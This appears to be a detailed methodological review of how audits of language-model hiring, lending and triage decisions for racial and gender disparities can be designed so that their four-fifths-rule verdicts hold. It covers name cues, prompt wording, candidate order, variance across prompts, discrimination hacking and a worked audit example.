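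The gender result is hard to attribute to wording, because the main comparison also changed the job titles. The competitive advertisements were for posts such as regional director, and the collaborative ones were for posts such as patient care coordinator. The race comparison avoids this problem, since both versions of each advertisement had the same title. But one version promised bias-aware evaluation and welcomed underrepresented candidates, while the other asked for people who mirrored the company's culture, and a recruiter could reasonably read those as different instructions.

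The text a model reads may also come from another model. In a simulation by Zollo and colleagues, small language models summarised 250 invented résumés for a social work job, each under four names suggesting different ethnic groups. Another model then read the summaries and decided whom to interview. When Llama 2 7B wrote the summaries, the interview rate was about 5 percentage points higher for White candidates than for Black and Hispanic candidates. When Gemma 2 2B wrote them, the largest gap between groups was under 2 points. The decisions were significantly less biased when Llama summarised the résumés without names and the researchers added the names afterwards, so most of the gap probably came from the summaries. An employer using such a system could change its impact ratio by replacing the summariser, without changing the prompt that asks for a decision.

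### When a small change flips a four-fifths verdict

Rewording the prompt can change an impact ratio by widening or narrowing the gap between groups, or by making the model stricter or more lenient with everyone. The example below applies both kinds of change to two invented models, one close to the threshold and one far from it.

| | Model near the threshold | Model far from the threshold |
|---|---|---|
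| Original prompt | 30% and 25%, ratio 0.83 (pass) | 92% and 90%, ratio 0.98 (pass) |
| New wording widens the gap by 2 points | 31% and 24%, ratio 0.77 (fail) | 93% and 89%, ratio 0.96 (pass) |
| New wording lowers both rates by 10 points | 20% and 15%, ratio 0.75 (fail) | 82% and 80%, ratio 0.98 (pass) |

A shift of ten points is within the range that Gan's team found for agreement with stereotypes, though selection rates may vary less. Wording that makes a model stricter doesn't always lower the ratio. If the new wording had cut both of the first model's rates by a third, to 20% and 16.7%, the ratio would have stayed at 0.83.

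Real audits give similar results. In Gao, Jiang and Yan's audit, Claude 3 Haiku failed with a gender ratio of 0.79. A wording that narrowed the gap by one point would raise the ratio to about 0.82, and the model would pass. Widening GPT-3.5-turbo's race gap by one point would lower its ratio only from 0.98 to 0.97.

The risk of a flip also depends on how much the ratio varies between wordings. Suppose the logarithm of the ratio, measured with unlimited data for each wording, is normally distributed across wordings. A standard deviation of 0.05 on that scale means the ratio typically varies by about 5%.

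| Typical ratio across wordings | Chance of a ratio below 0.8 if wordings vary it by 5% | Chance if they vary it by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 23% | 36% |
| 0.90 | 1% | 12% |
| 0.98 | under 0.01% | 2% |

Larger changes to the prompt can substantially lower even a ratio of 0.98. Mistral's ratio fell from 0.98 to 0.76, a drop of about 22%, which would be extremely unlikely if prompts varied the ratio by only 5%.

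## Do the answer format, the order of candidates or the demographic cue change the verdict?

Asking a model to judge candidates together instead of one at a time can change which group comes out ahead. In *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026), fourteen models judged requests for charitable aid. They slightly favoured Black, Hispanic and Asian names over White ones when rating requests one at a time, but placed Asian names slightly below White ones when ranking requests side by side.

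### Rating, ranking and dividing money

Lukk wrote 75 appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, modelled on real campaigns from the fundraising site GoFundMe. Each appeal appeared under names suggesting four races and two genders, with no other cue to either in the text. In one task the models rated a single appeal's priority from 1 to 5, and in another they ranked two, four or five appeals. The table compares each group with White names, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

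| Names | Rated singly, in points | Ranked together, in places |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.09 higher (0.05 to 0.14) | no clear difference |
| Hispanic | 0.06 higher (0.02 to 0.11) | 0.044 lower (−0.002 to 0.090) |
| Asian | 0.05 higher (0.005 to 0.09) | 0.067 lower (0.017 to 0.116) |

Only Asian names have a clear advantage in one task and a clear disadvantage in the other, and their advantage in the rating task barely differs from zero. Lukk's intervals also don't account for differences between individual names, and each combination of race and gender had only five names.

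A gap of 0.067 places would not come close to failing the four-fifths rule. Suppose a model ranks four equally strong applicants, an employer selects only the one in first place, and one group ranks g places below three others that are level with each other. That group loses each head-to-head comparison with probability 1/2 + g/4. In the standard statistical model of rankings, two applicants' chances of coming first are in the same proportion as their chances against each other, so

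impact ratio = (2 − g) / (2 + g)

For 0.067 places the ratio is about 0.94. It would take a gap of about 0.22 places to bring it down to 0.8.

In a third task, the models divided $10,000 among the appeals. Lukk calls a set of appeals transparent if they are identical apart from the names, and disguised if each name comes with a different story. In transparent sets that varied race or gender, the median model gave everyone the same amount every time. In disguised sets, it split the money equally in 2% of race comparisons and 28% of gender comparisons, and the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121.

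Lukk concludes that transparent audits understate the disparities the same models produce in more realistic conditions. That may be right, but $121 is an average of absolute gaps, which chance tends to inflate. Each race received 120 awards per model in the disguised sets. If individual awards had a standard deviation of $1,000 for reasons unrelated to the names, chance alone would produce an average gap of roughly $100. An equal split has no such noise, so chance inflates the two figures by different amounts.

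The reason for a person's need had a much larger effect than the person's name. People whose hardship had an outside cause received $469 more on average than people who had partly caused it themselves.

### The same test in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the reversal also occurs in decisions that regulators watch. From AgentFairBench they took 12 invented profiles each for hiring, lending and emergency triage, and they combined every profile with the 40 full names that Lukk had used. Five models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5-397B) rated each application from 1 to 5, gave it a yes-or-no decision, and ranked applications in sets of four. Including follow-up experiments, they made 40,726 requests to the models.

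Before collecting any data, the researchers chose their main test, a comparison of the Black–White gap in hiring ratings with the same gap in hiring rankings. A reversal would produce a large difference between the two gaps. The difference was 0.01 standard deviations (95% interval −0.15 to 0.17). The researchers did not find the reversal, but the interval is wide enough to include one as large as Lukk's.

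None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests. They covered three domains, three answer formats and four contrasts: Black, Hispanic and Asian names against White ones, and women against men.

The names may still have affected ratings. Black names scored 0.047 points higher than White names in hiring, about half of Lukk's figure, and 0.045 points higher in lending. The lending gap is about three standard errors from zero. If names made no difference, at least one of 36 independent comparisons would show a gap that strong about 8% of the time. These results are weak evidence that Black names receive a small rating advantage, like the one Lukk found. The advantage did not appear in triage, where the gap was 0.003 points.

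The yes-or-no decisions matter most for a disparate-impact test. The models shortlisted 56% of the job applications. The rate for Black names was 0.2 percentage points lower than for White names, with an interval from 0.5 points lower to 0.2 points higher. That gap is about one decision out of the 600 made for each race, and the impact ratio is above 0.99.

Changing the name almost never turned a yes into a no, probably because few of the 12 profiles were borderline. The audit shows that these models treated these profiles alike regardless of name, but it provides much less information about borderline applicants. Having the models submit their decisions as function calls, as automated hiring software would, made no clear difference, although the interval was wider, from 1.2 points against Black names to 4.2 points in their favour.

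### How small a disparity the study could rule out

To check that their methods could detect a disparity, Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial ones of known size in the triage rankings and ran their usual analysis:

| Planted disparity, in standard deviations | Estimated disparity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
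| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates follow the planted sizes, but the intervals for the two smallest include zero. Lukk's ranking penalty of 0.067 places is about 0.06 standard deviations, so the analysis would probably have missed it in triage. The check also covers only the statistics, not how strongly the models react to a name.

Vohra and Ravikiran's better evidence comes from equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out every gap larger than a chosen margin. A test succeeds if the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. The researchers set the margins at the gap sizes Lukk had published, 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 places for rankings.

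The hiring ratings passed, since the interval reached only 0.084 points. The hiring rankings failed at first, because the interval reached 0.174 places with 150 disguised sets per model. The researchers then had each model rank another 600 sets, which brought the interval down to 0.052 places, inside the margin. Adding data after a failed test can bias the result, but the new sets would have passed on their own, with an interval reaching about 0.055 places.

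They added no ranking data for lending or triage, so the study can rule out a ranking penalty of the published size only in hiring. The next table shows the gap between Black and White names that each set of rankings had an 80% chance of detecting. The last column is only a rough guide because it converts that gap with the formula above.

| Rankings | Minimum detectable gap, in places | Approximate impact ratio |
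|---|---|---|
| Hiring, original data | 0.251 | 0.78 |
| Hiring, with the extra sets | 0.074 | 0.93 |
| Lending | 0.132 | 0.88 |
| Triage | 0.232 | 0.79 |

By this conversion, the triage rankings would miss a disparity right at the four-fifths line about a quarter of the time.

Even in hiring, the exclusion does not extend to Asian names. The 0.052 figure is for Black names, for which Lukk found no ranking penalty. The 0.067 margin comes from Asian names, and Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring results for those names are too imprecise to rule out a penalty of that size. For example, the difference between rating and ranking was −0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.29 to 0.24.

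The two studies' ranking instructions also differed. Lukk required a strict order, while Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties and suggest that forcing an order may have produced part of the reversal. This seems unlikely to be the main explanation. When they recalculated Lukk's results, the penalty for Asian names was larger in disguised sets (0.075 places) than in transparent ones (0.050). In their own study, the models never used ties in disguised sets, so a rule against ties should have the least effect there.

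A difference in materials is a more plausible explanation. Vohra and Ravikiran gave Lukk's original appeals to their five models and got results in the same directions, with Asian names 0.064 places lower in rankings and Black names 0.193 points higher in ratings. Both intervals include zero, so this is only weak evidence that Lukk's results replicate. Charity appeals, or the way Lukk wrote them, may produce an effect that résumés and credit files don't.

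### A wording effect that came from the applications

Vohra and Ravikiran also reworded their hiring instructions in two ways. Under one rewording, Black names appeared to score 0.32 standard deviations below White names, more than six times the largest demographic effect in their rankings. An auditor who stopped at this result would have reported that a harmless paraphrase created serious racial bias.

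The cause was a mistake in how the experiment assigned names to applications. For the paraphrase test, the researchers used only some of the possible combinations, and their rotation of names repeated in step with the order of the applications, so the same applications kept going to the same groups. Black names had received weaker applications, which had averaged 2.96 points under the *original* wording, compared with 3.39 for those given to White names.

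When the researchers compared the groups on the same applications, one paraphrase of the prompt changed the racial gap by only −0.01 standard deviations (interval −0.07 to 0.06), and the other changed it by −0.02. They then reassigned the names so that each application was paired equally often with each group, and the changes were 0.01 and −0.01.

This adds to the evidence that rewording alone has little effect on hiring ratings, though it covers only two paraphrases in one domain. It also shows how easily a name-substitution audit can lose its main advantage, which is that both groups have identical applications. An auditor who tests only a subset of combinations to save money has to check that the applications still match.

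### The order of candidates

Vohra and Ravikiran claim in their title that the audit decides the verdict, and they base much of that claim on list order. In disguised sets, the candidate listed first ranked 0.11 places higher (interval 0.03 to 0.18). This effect is 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect on the same rankings.

The position effect is almost twice as large as the largest demographic effect, but the data don't establish a real difference. The estimated difference is 0.045 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.167 to 0.057. The interval is lopsided because the demographic figure is the largest of twelve estimates, and repeatedly resampling the data, as the researchers did, tends to inflate a maximum.

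A position effect changes a verdict about race only if one group appears first more often than another. Vohra and Ravikiran put every group in every position equally often, so the effect cancelled out of their comparisons. The paraphrases and function calls made no detectable difference either. Their experiments support the narrower claim that a badly balanced audit can produce a disparity larger than any the models showed.

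In an audit that always listed White candidates first, an order advantage of 0.11 places would lower the other groups' impact ratio to about 0.90 even if the model ignored names. If the true ratio were 0.86, this effect would turn a pass into a failure. The same could happen with an employer's real applicants if they are listed alphabetically and surnames from one group tend to come earlier.

Order can matter more in longer lists. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) had models rank lists of 15 résumés, one of which matched the job. ChatGLM3-6B, a small model not specially trained for the task, did well when the matching résumé came first but was severely biased by its position. Ordinary fine-tuning on such lists left a model highly sensitive to position, but a method designed to reduce this sensitivity made the results much more stable. Rozado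 also reports order effects in forced choices between two people. Swapping the names on the same files keeps these effects from favouring either gender.

### Whether models recognise the test

Lukk suggests that models may have split the money equally because they recognised a bias test and gave the socially acceptable answer. To investigate this, Vohra and Ravikiran built four kinds of ranking set. They recorded how often the models tied all the candidates, then showed each model its own request in a new session and asked what it was for.

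| What differed within the set | Sets tied | Called a fairness test, multiple choice | Called a fairness or bias test, own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the race suggested by the name | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Only a hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| The application and the race | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| The application, with names from one group | 0% | 74% | 5% |

The second row matters most because models that tied candidates to hide a racial preference would have no reason to tie candidates who differed only in a hobby. The simplest explanation is that the applications were equally good and the instructions allowed ties. But the models called those sets bias tests just as often, so the experiment can't show whether they tied candidates because they recognized a test or because the applications were identical in quality. In either case, an auditor can't learn from a transparent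 ranking how a model would treat different applicants.

The multiple-choice question is a poor measure of recognition. The models picked "fairness test" for 74% of the sets in the last row, which contained no comparison between groups. Offering that answer evidently prompted them to choose it. The free-text answers are more believable, but the researchers scored them with an unvalidated keyword rule, and an answer given after the ranking doesn't show that a model recognized a test while ranking.

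When the models received one application at a time, their free-text output never described the task as a fairness test. Most name-substitution audits in hiring also present applications one at a time, so recognition of the test is mainly a concern for audits that put nearly identical candidates side by side.

### Names, dialect and other cues

A demographic cue is whatever signals group membership to the model. Nearly all of the hiring audits use names. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tests whether other cues give the same result, using 14.8 million prompts on GPT-5.2, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo2-7B. The prompts were requests for advice on whether to see a doctor about a symptom, what salary to ask for, and whether an employer or landlord had broken the law.

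The researchers signalled the user's race in four ways. They added a first name, as if from the chatbot's memory of the user, or a plain label such as "a Black male". They placed an earlier conversation by a real Black or White user before the question. They also had a model translate the question into African American English, and a native speaker checked the translations.

For each question, the researchers measured how much a cue changed the answer compared with the same question without a cue. They then calculated how strongly these changes correlated between cues for the same racial group. A correlation of 1 would mean that two cues raised and lowered the answers to the same questions in the same pattern.

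| Cues for the same racial group | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Names from two different lists | 0.99 |
| Earlier conversations from two different collections | 0.92 |
| Names and explicit labels | 0.84 |
| Dialect and the other cues | 0.49 |

The name lists hardly overlapped, yet their answers correlated at 0.99. This doesn't show that the lists would agree on the small difference between answers for Black and White names, which is what an audit measures. The answers for Black names and White names also correlated at about 0.99, so most of what the lists have in common is the effect of adding any name to the prompt.

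Tonneau and colleagues divided the average outcome for Black users by the average for White users, separately for each cue. In eight of the nine combinations of model and type of advice, at least two cues gave ratios on opposite sides of 1, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. The same was true for gender, also in eight of nine combinations. The two cues therefore clearly disagreed, but they did not necessarily both show a clear gap. For Llama's legal advice, the Black–White ratios ran from 0.950 to 1.000, so Black users were not clearly ahead under any cue.

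Across every cue, model and type of advice, the Black–White ratio stayed between about 0.92 and 1.08. It varied most across cues for OLMo2's salary advice, from 0.92 to 1.006. If these were ratios of selection rates, all of them would pass the four-fifths rule. Changing the cue can reverse which group the model favours without changing the four-fifths verdict, though it could change that verdict for a model near the threshold.

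Tonneau and colleagues warn that an audit with a single cue would get the direction of a gap wrong in a quarter to a third of cases. For race, 32.4% of single-cue results disagreed with the most common conclusion. But some of the disagreements are probably between a gap and no clear gap, rather than between opposite gaps. For GPT-5.2's medical advice, five of the eight cue sources disagreed with the most common conclusion, which is possible only if there were more than two conclusions.

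The dialect comparison also differs from the name comparison, in which both groups get an added line and the general effect of adding one cancels out. For dialect, the researchers compared a question rewritten in African American English with the original in standard English, which carries no racial cue. Rewriting a question also changes its grammar and formality, and some of the gap may come from those changes.

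The models often didn't connect a cue with a race. The researchers asked them to classify each user as Black, White or unknown, and counted how often they identified the users with Black cues:

| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | 99% | 99% | 65% |
| Dialect | 15% | 10% | 0% |
| Names, depending on the list | 5% to 11% | 9% to 36% | 0% |
| Earlier conversation | under 2% | under 1% | 0% |

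A name audit could hide a disparity if the model rarely infers race from names. If a model selected Black applicants 5 percentage points less often whenever it inferred their race, but did so for only one name in ten, the audit would measure a gap of half a point. The same model might infer race far more often from a full résumé that includes a surname, a college and a list of clubs. But a model's classifications only roughly predict its behaviour. OLMo2 never classified a user as Black from dialect, yet dialect changed its advice more than it changed the advice of either of the other two models.

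### What a name signals besides race

Names in the lists that Tonneau and colleagues used can suggest more than race. One list's White names include Boruch, Yitzchok and Niamh, which may suggest a religion or an Irish family at least as strongly as being White. Its Black names include Mamadou and Fatou, which are common in West Africa. Another list's Black names include Hattie, Mamie and Roosevelt, which might suggest an older person. Its White names include Micahel, which a model could take for a careless misspelling of Michael.

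Social class is the oldest of these worries. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked for it using mothers' education, and Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that their own design can't separate class from race. They also note that names differ in how foreign they seem to people. Familiarity is a separate problem, since some names appear far more often than others in a model's training data, and the model's output may change for a rare name regardless of the group that name suggests.

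Lukk tried to remove some of this by choosing names with similar ratings for competence and hard work. In an earlier survey, Americans had judged several hundred full names for race, competence and how hardworking the person sounded. Lukk kept the 84 that clearly suggested one race, then chose the five closest to average on the other two traits for each combination of race and gender. Vohra and Ravikiran used the same 40 names.

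Matching the names makes it easier to attribute a gap to race alone, but it may also make the gap smaller. If a model marks down Black applicants because it associates typical Black names with lower competence, an audit that uses the names least subject to that association will miss part of the discrimination it is meant to find. This might help explain why both studies found such small effects, although neither tested unmatched names.

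How much it matters that names can signal class as well as race depends on the legal question. Someone trying to prove disparate treatment needs to show that the model responded to race, which is harder if the names also suggest poverty. Disparate impact doesn't depend on the reason. If a model penalises names that sound working-class, and Black applicants are more likely to have such names, it still disadvantages Black applicants. A list used to test for disparate impact should therefore resemble the names of the people who will apply, which a list matched on competence probably doesn't.

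When a test uses only a few names per group, one unusual name can look like a group difference. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, used two names per group in one part of their study and compared every group with White men. Google's Gemma 3 12B rated the pain of all seven other groups slightly higher. Nearly all the difference came from one of the two White male names. The other groups scored 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker on a 10-point scale, but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh.

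Young and Matthews also compared names with explicit labels, using 24 configurations of 17 models. None of their 1,386 comparisons was significant after a correction across the whole study. Six were significant under a looser correction within each configuration, all with explicit labels and all favouring Black patients over White men. This fits the idea that models respond more carefully when race is stated. But for one of the models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Black men's pain scores were 0.147 points higher with labels and 0.140 points higher with names. These estimates are practically the same, although only the difference with labels was significant.

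The largest of the six gaps in opioid offers was about 10 percentage points. Even at the study's lowest offer rate for White men, 74%, a gap that size gives an impact ratio of about 0.88.

### Writing style

People also reveal their background through the way they write. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) studied this with real consumer complaints about US financial companies. Two language models rewrote each complaint in 36 styles, combining different ages, levels of education, social classes and places, with instructions to keep every fact. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and Jev, a system that returns a probability for each option, then decided whether the company should do nothing, fix something or pay money. Priest did not vary race, gender or dialect.

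On 1,000 complaints reserved for the final test, the systems were slightly more generous to styles associated with older, college-educated and higher-status writers. The largest gap in the share receiving money was 0.47 percentage points, between GPT-4o-mini's decisions on college and high-school styles, for an impact ratio of 0.95. The systems did respond to the text, since changing facts that bore on the remedy had at least 49 times the effect of the largest style gap.

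The ratio looks reassuring partly because GPT-4o-mini awarded money in 8.6% of cases, although its prompt gave the rate for banks as about 3%. Across all 3,000 complaints, including an earlier exploratory set, the award rate was 0.84 percentage points higher for high-status styles than for low-status ones, a ratio of 0.92. If a bank made the system strict enough to pay 3% of complainants and the gap stayed the same, the ratio would be about 0.75. The gap would probably shrink too, so 0.75 is closer to a worst case than a forecast.

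Individual decisions changed more than the group averages. In 2.6% to 6.3% of comparisons, depending on the system, the customer received money for one version of a complaint but not for the other. Style does not explain all of these differences, because about 3% of GPT-4o-mini's decisions changed when Priest later resubmitted identical texts.

The rewriting also introduced errors. Two other models compared a sample of the new versions with the originals. One flagged changes that could affect the remedy in 3.3% of the sample, and the other in 11.7%. Answers still differed almost as often across versions that neither model flagged, so altered facts don't explain most of the instability.

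Priest broke down the variation in Jev's probability of awarding money across versions of the same complaint. Consistent effects of the writer's apparent background accounted for only 1.6% of this variation, while systematic differences between the two models that had written the versions accounted for 47%. An audit in which one model wrote the high-status complaints and another wrote the low-status ones could therefore report a class gap that came mostly from differences between the models.

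## How can an audit be designed so that its verdict holds?

Priest could trace the variation in Jev's answers to its sources because the study had varied them separately. An auditor who uses several prompts, names and applications can do the same for a gap between groups. The variance of the average gap is roughly

(variance across prompts)/P + (variance across name pairs)/K + (variance across applications)/N + (variance across calls)/C

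P is the number of prompts, K the number of name pairs (one name from each group), N the number of applications, and C the number of pairs of calls. A fuller version adds interactions, such as a wording that matters only for weak applications.

Suppose the true gap varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. With one prompt, this variation alone leaves an uncertainty of 1.96 × 2, or about 4 points either way, however many applications the auditor runs. With ten prompts, it leaves 1.96 × 2/√10, or about 1.2 points either way.

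The next table adds the other sources of variation, assuming standard deviations of 1.5 points across name pairs, 10 across applications and 22 across calls. Each application gets one pair of calls under one prompt.

| Prompts | Name pairs | Applications | Uncertainty in the gap, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 4.3 points |
| 1 | 10 | 10,000 | 4.1 points |
| 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 2.2 points |
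| 10 | 40 | 10,000 | 1.4 points |

Spreading an audit's 1,000 applications over ten prompts instead of one halves the uncertainty with the same number of model calls. Increasing the number of applications to 10,000 while keeping a single prompt barely reduces it.

### Measuring the hidden error

Messing's April 2026 paper on hidden measurement error turns this kind of breakdown into a planning method. The researcher runs a small pilot that combines different items, prompt wordings, temperatures and models. A statistical model then estimates how much variance each contributes, and a formula like the one above predicts the error of any larger design.

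In the AILuminate safety benchmark, language models judge whether other models' answers are safe. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, while the wording of the judge's prompt accounted for less than 0.5%. In this benchmark and a study of political text, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected standard errors.

Messing also used data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two model answers is better. Three judge models scored 4,676 of these contests under five prompt wordings, and Messing treated the average over all fifteen combinations as the true value. A nominal 95% interval based on one judge and one wording did reasonably well with 100 contests, but with 2,000 it contained the true value only 78% of the time. The extra data narrowed the interval around the result for that one combination, which differed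 from the average. The corrected intervals contained the true value at least 95% of the time.

A hiring audit usually has no separate judge, because the audited model makes the decision. It therefore avoids the largest source of error in AILuminate. Prompt wording accounted for only a small share of the error there, which suggests that assuming a 2-point spread across prompts may be too pessimistic. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a hiring audit with 4,100 résumés, also found that changes in wording had little effect. The researchers reran the audit on four small models after dropping an instruction to use the full range of scores, and again after telling the models to score identical candidates identically. The average disparity fell from 0.067 to 0.064 and 0.061, respectively. But the company description that Karvonen and Marks added had a much larger effect, so an auditor should measure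 the spread in a pilot instead of using a figure from another study.

### Which prompts should count?

Messing's results on the MMLU exam show how much an audit's findings can depend on which prompts the auditor includes. Four wordings gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance. Messing had excluded a fifth wording, which didn't ask for a letter answer and so produced many cut-off replies. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance to 70%.

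The right set of prompts depends on the audit's claim. *New Report* (2026), by the US standards institute NIST, similarly distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of benchmark questions from its accuracy on all similar questions. The second usually has a wider uncertainty interval, because the benchmark contains only a sample of those questions.

An employer with one fixed prompt needs a verdict on that prompt, so it should use all its calls to test it. Zollo and colleagues quote a 2024 White House memo that told federal agencies to make testing conditions "mirror as closely as possible" those of actual use. Averaging over other prompts could hide a failure. If the employer's prompt gives a ratio of 0.70 and nine alternatives give 0.95, the average is 0.925, even though all the employer's applicants are assessed with the prompt that gives 0.70.

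The argument for testing more prompts anyway is that few prompts stay fixed. A recruiter may add a line about company culture, or a new job may need new instructions, and the employer can't learn from an audit of the old prompt whether the edit matters. A sensible compromise is to base the verdict on the prompt in use and also test a few likely edits for early warning of problems, reporting each result separately.

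A vendor or researcher making a general claim about a model needs a sample of plausible prompts, but there is no complete list to sample from. Messing requires the prompts to share the same task, scoring criteria, inserted content, answer format and level of reasoning. The type of variation among such prompts still matters. In tests by Romanou and colleagues, typos and spacing errors did more harm than paraphrasing. The researchers suggest that paraphrases written by a language model may be unusually easy for models because they standardise the language. Prompts collected from real employers would avoid that problem.

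### Trying prompts until one passes

Anyone free to choose an audit's prompts can choose them to get a particular result. Suppose a tool that should fail the audit passes with 30% of prompts, and the results for different prompts are independent. A vendor who tries ten prompts has a 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%, chance of at least one pass, and can publish that result alone. With ten paraphrases of the same prompt, the chance would probably be lower because the results would be more similar.

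Repeating an audit can produce the desired verdict by chance, even if the wording of the prompt has no effect. A model that selects 50% of one group and 35% of the other passes an audit with 50 applications per group about 29% of the time. Ten such audits, each with the same prompt but fresh applications, would produce at least one pass about 97% of the time. With 500 applications per group, the chance of at least one pass in ten falls to about a third. A critic could also repeat audits until a fair model fails. At a 50% selection rate, a fair model fails an audit with 100 applications per group 11% of the time, so ten audits have a 69% chance of producing at least one failure.

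Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, call this "discrimination hacking", by analogy with p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one is statistically significant. They trained four kinds of prediction model on Boston mortgage data, using a method meant to equalise approval rates for men and women, on each of ten random splits of the data into training and test sets. Logistic regression had the largest average gap in approval rates, about 20 percentage points, compared with 9 to 11 for the others. On its best split, the gap was only 6.7 points, and it looked like the fairest of the four. A developer who used only that split would have picked the model that was most discriminatory on average, perhaps in good faith.

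Searching for a fairer model or prompt is worthwhile, as Black and colleagues say. It can also find the less discriminatory alternative that the law may require. But luck probably raised the chosen model or prompt's score in the search, so the employer should test it again on new applications and report that result instead.

Choices about the analysis create the same opening. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) studied models that predicted who had public health insurance. They kept each model fixed and evaluated it in 28 ways, varying how they grouped races, whether they left out small groups, and which part of the population they tested. For 94.51% of models, the highest and lowest scores differed by at least 0.9 on a fairness scale from 0 to 1. That figure includes options the researchers discourage, such as dropping minority groups. Some options also used the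 largest difference among many racial groups, and a few people in a tiny group can push that score to an extreme. Simson and colleagues recommend reporting the results of every option. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes similar tricks, such as removing a sensitive characteristic from the analysis or picking whichever definition of fairness the system satisfies.

Scientists guard against p-hacking with preregistration, which means publishing the hypothesis and analysis plan before collecting the data. Black and colleagues recommend it for fairness tests, along with a record of every analysis the company ran. But Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, point out that anyone can query a released model in private, find a prompt that gives the desired answer, and only then register the plan. They propose registering first and running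 the study on the next suitable model to be released.

A test of the protocol used 20 models and 11 configurations of prompt and settings, on two tasks where the claimed effect did not exist. A configuration that produced a false effect on one model failed to produce it on the next in 73.9% of cases on one task and 72.7% on the other. In the second task, models judged which of two days' food had fewer calories, and 53 or more answers out of 100 for the later day counted as a false effect. Random answers would reach 53 about 31% of the time, so chance alone could explain a failure rate near 70%. The protocol still works in that case, because a false effect that arises by chance usually does not recur in a new test.

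An auditor who needs to test the current model can't wait for the next one, but can keep the applications and names secret. Black and colleagues suggest that regulators test models on hypothetical people the developer has never seen, and replace those people regularly so that developers can't tune their models to the test. Infrastructure for similar tests already exists. In July 2026, NIST launched a programme that measures models' general performance on data their developers can't access, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

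### A worked audit

Suppose a vendor sells a tool that reads résumés for customer-service jobs and answers yes or no. Each employer writes its own prompt. The vendor wants to claim that the tool's treatment of Black and White names satisfies the four-fifths rule on average over its customers' prompts.

Before calling the model, the auditor publishes a plan that states the aim, model version, temperature, analysis and margin. The tool passes if the whole 90% confidence interval for the Black–White ratio lies between 0.8 and 1.25, a range in which neither group's rate is below four-fifths of the other's. It fails if the whole interval lies outside that range, and otherwise the result is undecided. Under the plan, the auditor also counts a reply with no yes or no as a rejection and reports how often this happens for each group. Vladimirova and colleagues warn that many audits silently drop refusals,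 which hides any difference in how often a model refuses each group.

The auditor takes 2,000 past résumés and removes the names and other signs of race. The audit needs plenty of borderline résumés, where a name is most likely to matter. If there are too few, the auditor can make more by starting from a résumé that meets all the requirements and adding or removing up to three skills, as *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) does.

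Oversampling borderline résumés makes the ratio look worse than it is for real applicants, so the auditor has to weight the results. Suppose 10% of real applicants are clear acceptances, 30% are borderline and 60% are clear rejections. If the tool selects 50% of borderline résumés with White names and 38% with Black names, the ratio among borderline résumés is 0.76. Over the whole pool, the rates are 10% + 0.3 × 50% = 25% and 10% + 0.3 × 38% = 21.4%, for a ratio of 0.86. Without weighting, an audit that used only borderline résumés would fail this tool, even though it passes on the whole pool.

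Someone who didn't prepare the materials then checks them. *Qistas* (Alseelawi and Aljumaily, 2026) is a plan for testing how models treat Iraq's regional and religious communities. Reviewers checked its first 58 test items before any model was run. The items belonged to 25 groups built from common templates, and 24 of those groups failed at least one check. In some, the scoring criteria had leaked into the prompt. In others, swapping the name of a community broke the Arabic grammar, so a model could have reacted to the error.

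The auditor draws ten prompts at random from those the vendor's customers use. Each prompt gets its own 200 résumés and six name pairs. The auditor submits each résumé under both names in one pair, and each pair gets the same mix of strong, borderline and weak résumés. The auditor runs each version twice to measure call-to-call noise, which makes 8,000 calls in all.

Because the ten batches share no résumés or names, the spread among their ratios includes every source of error in the formula, and the analysis stays simple. But the auditor can't tell how much of the spread comes from the prompts and how much from the names. Using the same résumés and names for every prompt would help separate the two, though the analysis would be more complicated.

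The ten ratios are 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.91, 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.84, 0.82 and 0.77. Their logarithms average −0.127, with a standard deviation of 0.071, so the standard error is 0.071/√10, or 0.022. With only ten values, a 90% interval extends 1.83 standard errors either way. Converting back from logarithms gives an average ratio of 0.88, with an interval from 0.85 to 0.92, so the tool passes.

The auditor then checks that the audit could have caught a bad tool. Changing a random 15% of the yes answers for Black names to no should lower the ratio to about 0.75. The analysis gives 0.75, with an interval from 0.72 to 0.78, so the tool correctly fails the audit. This tests only the calculation, so the auditor can also run a version with an instruction in the prompt to prefer one group, to check that the model responds to the names at all. Vohra and Ravikiran also repeated their analysis, leaving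 out each name and each application in turn, to see whether any single one was responsible for the result.

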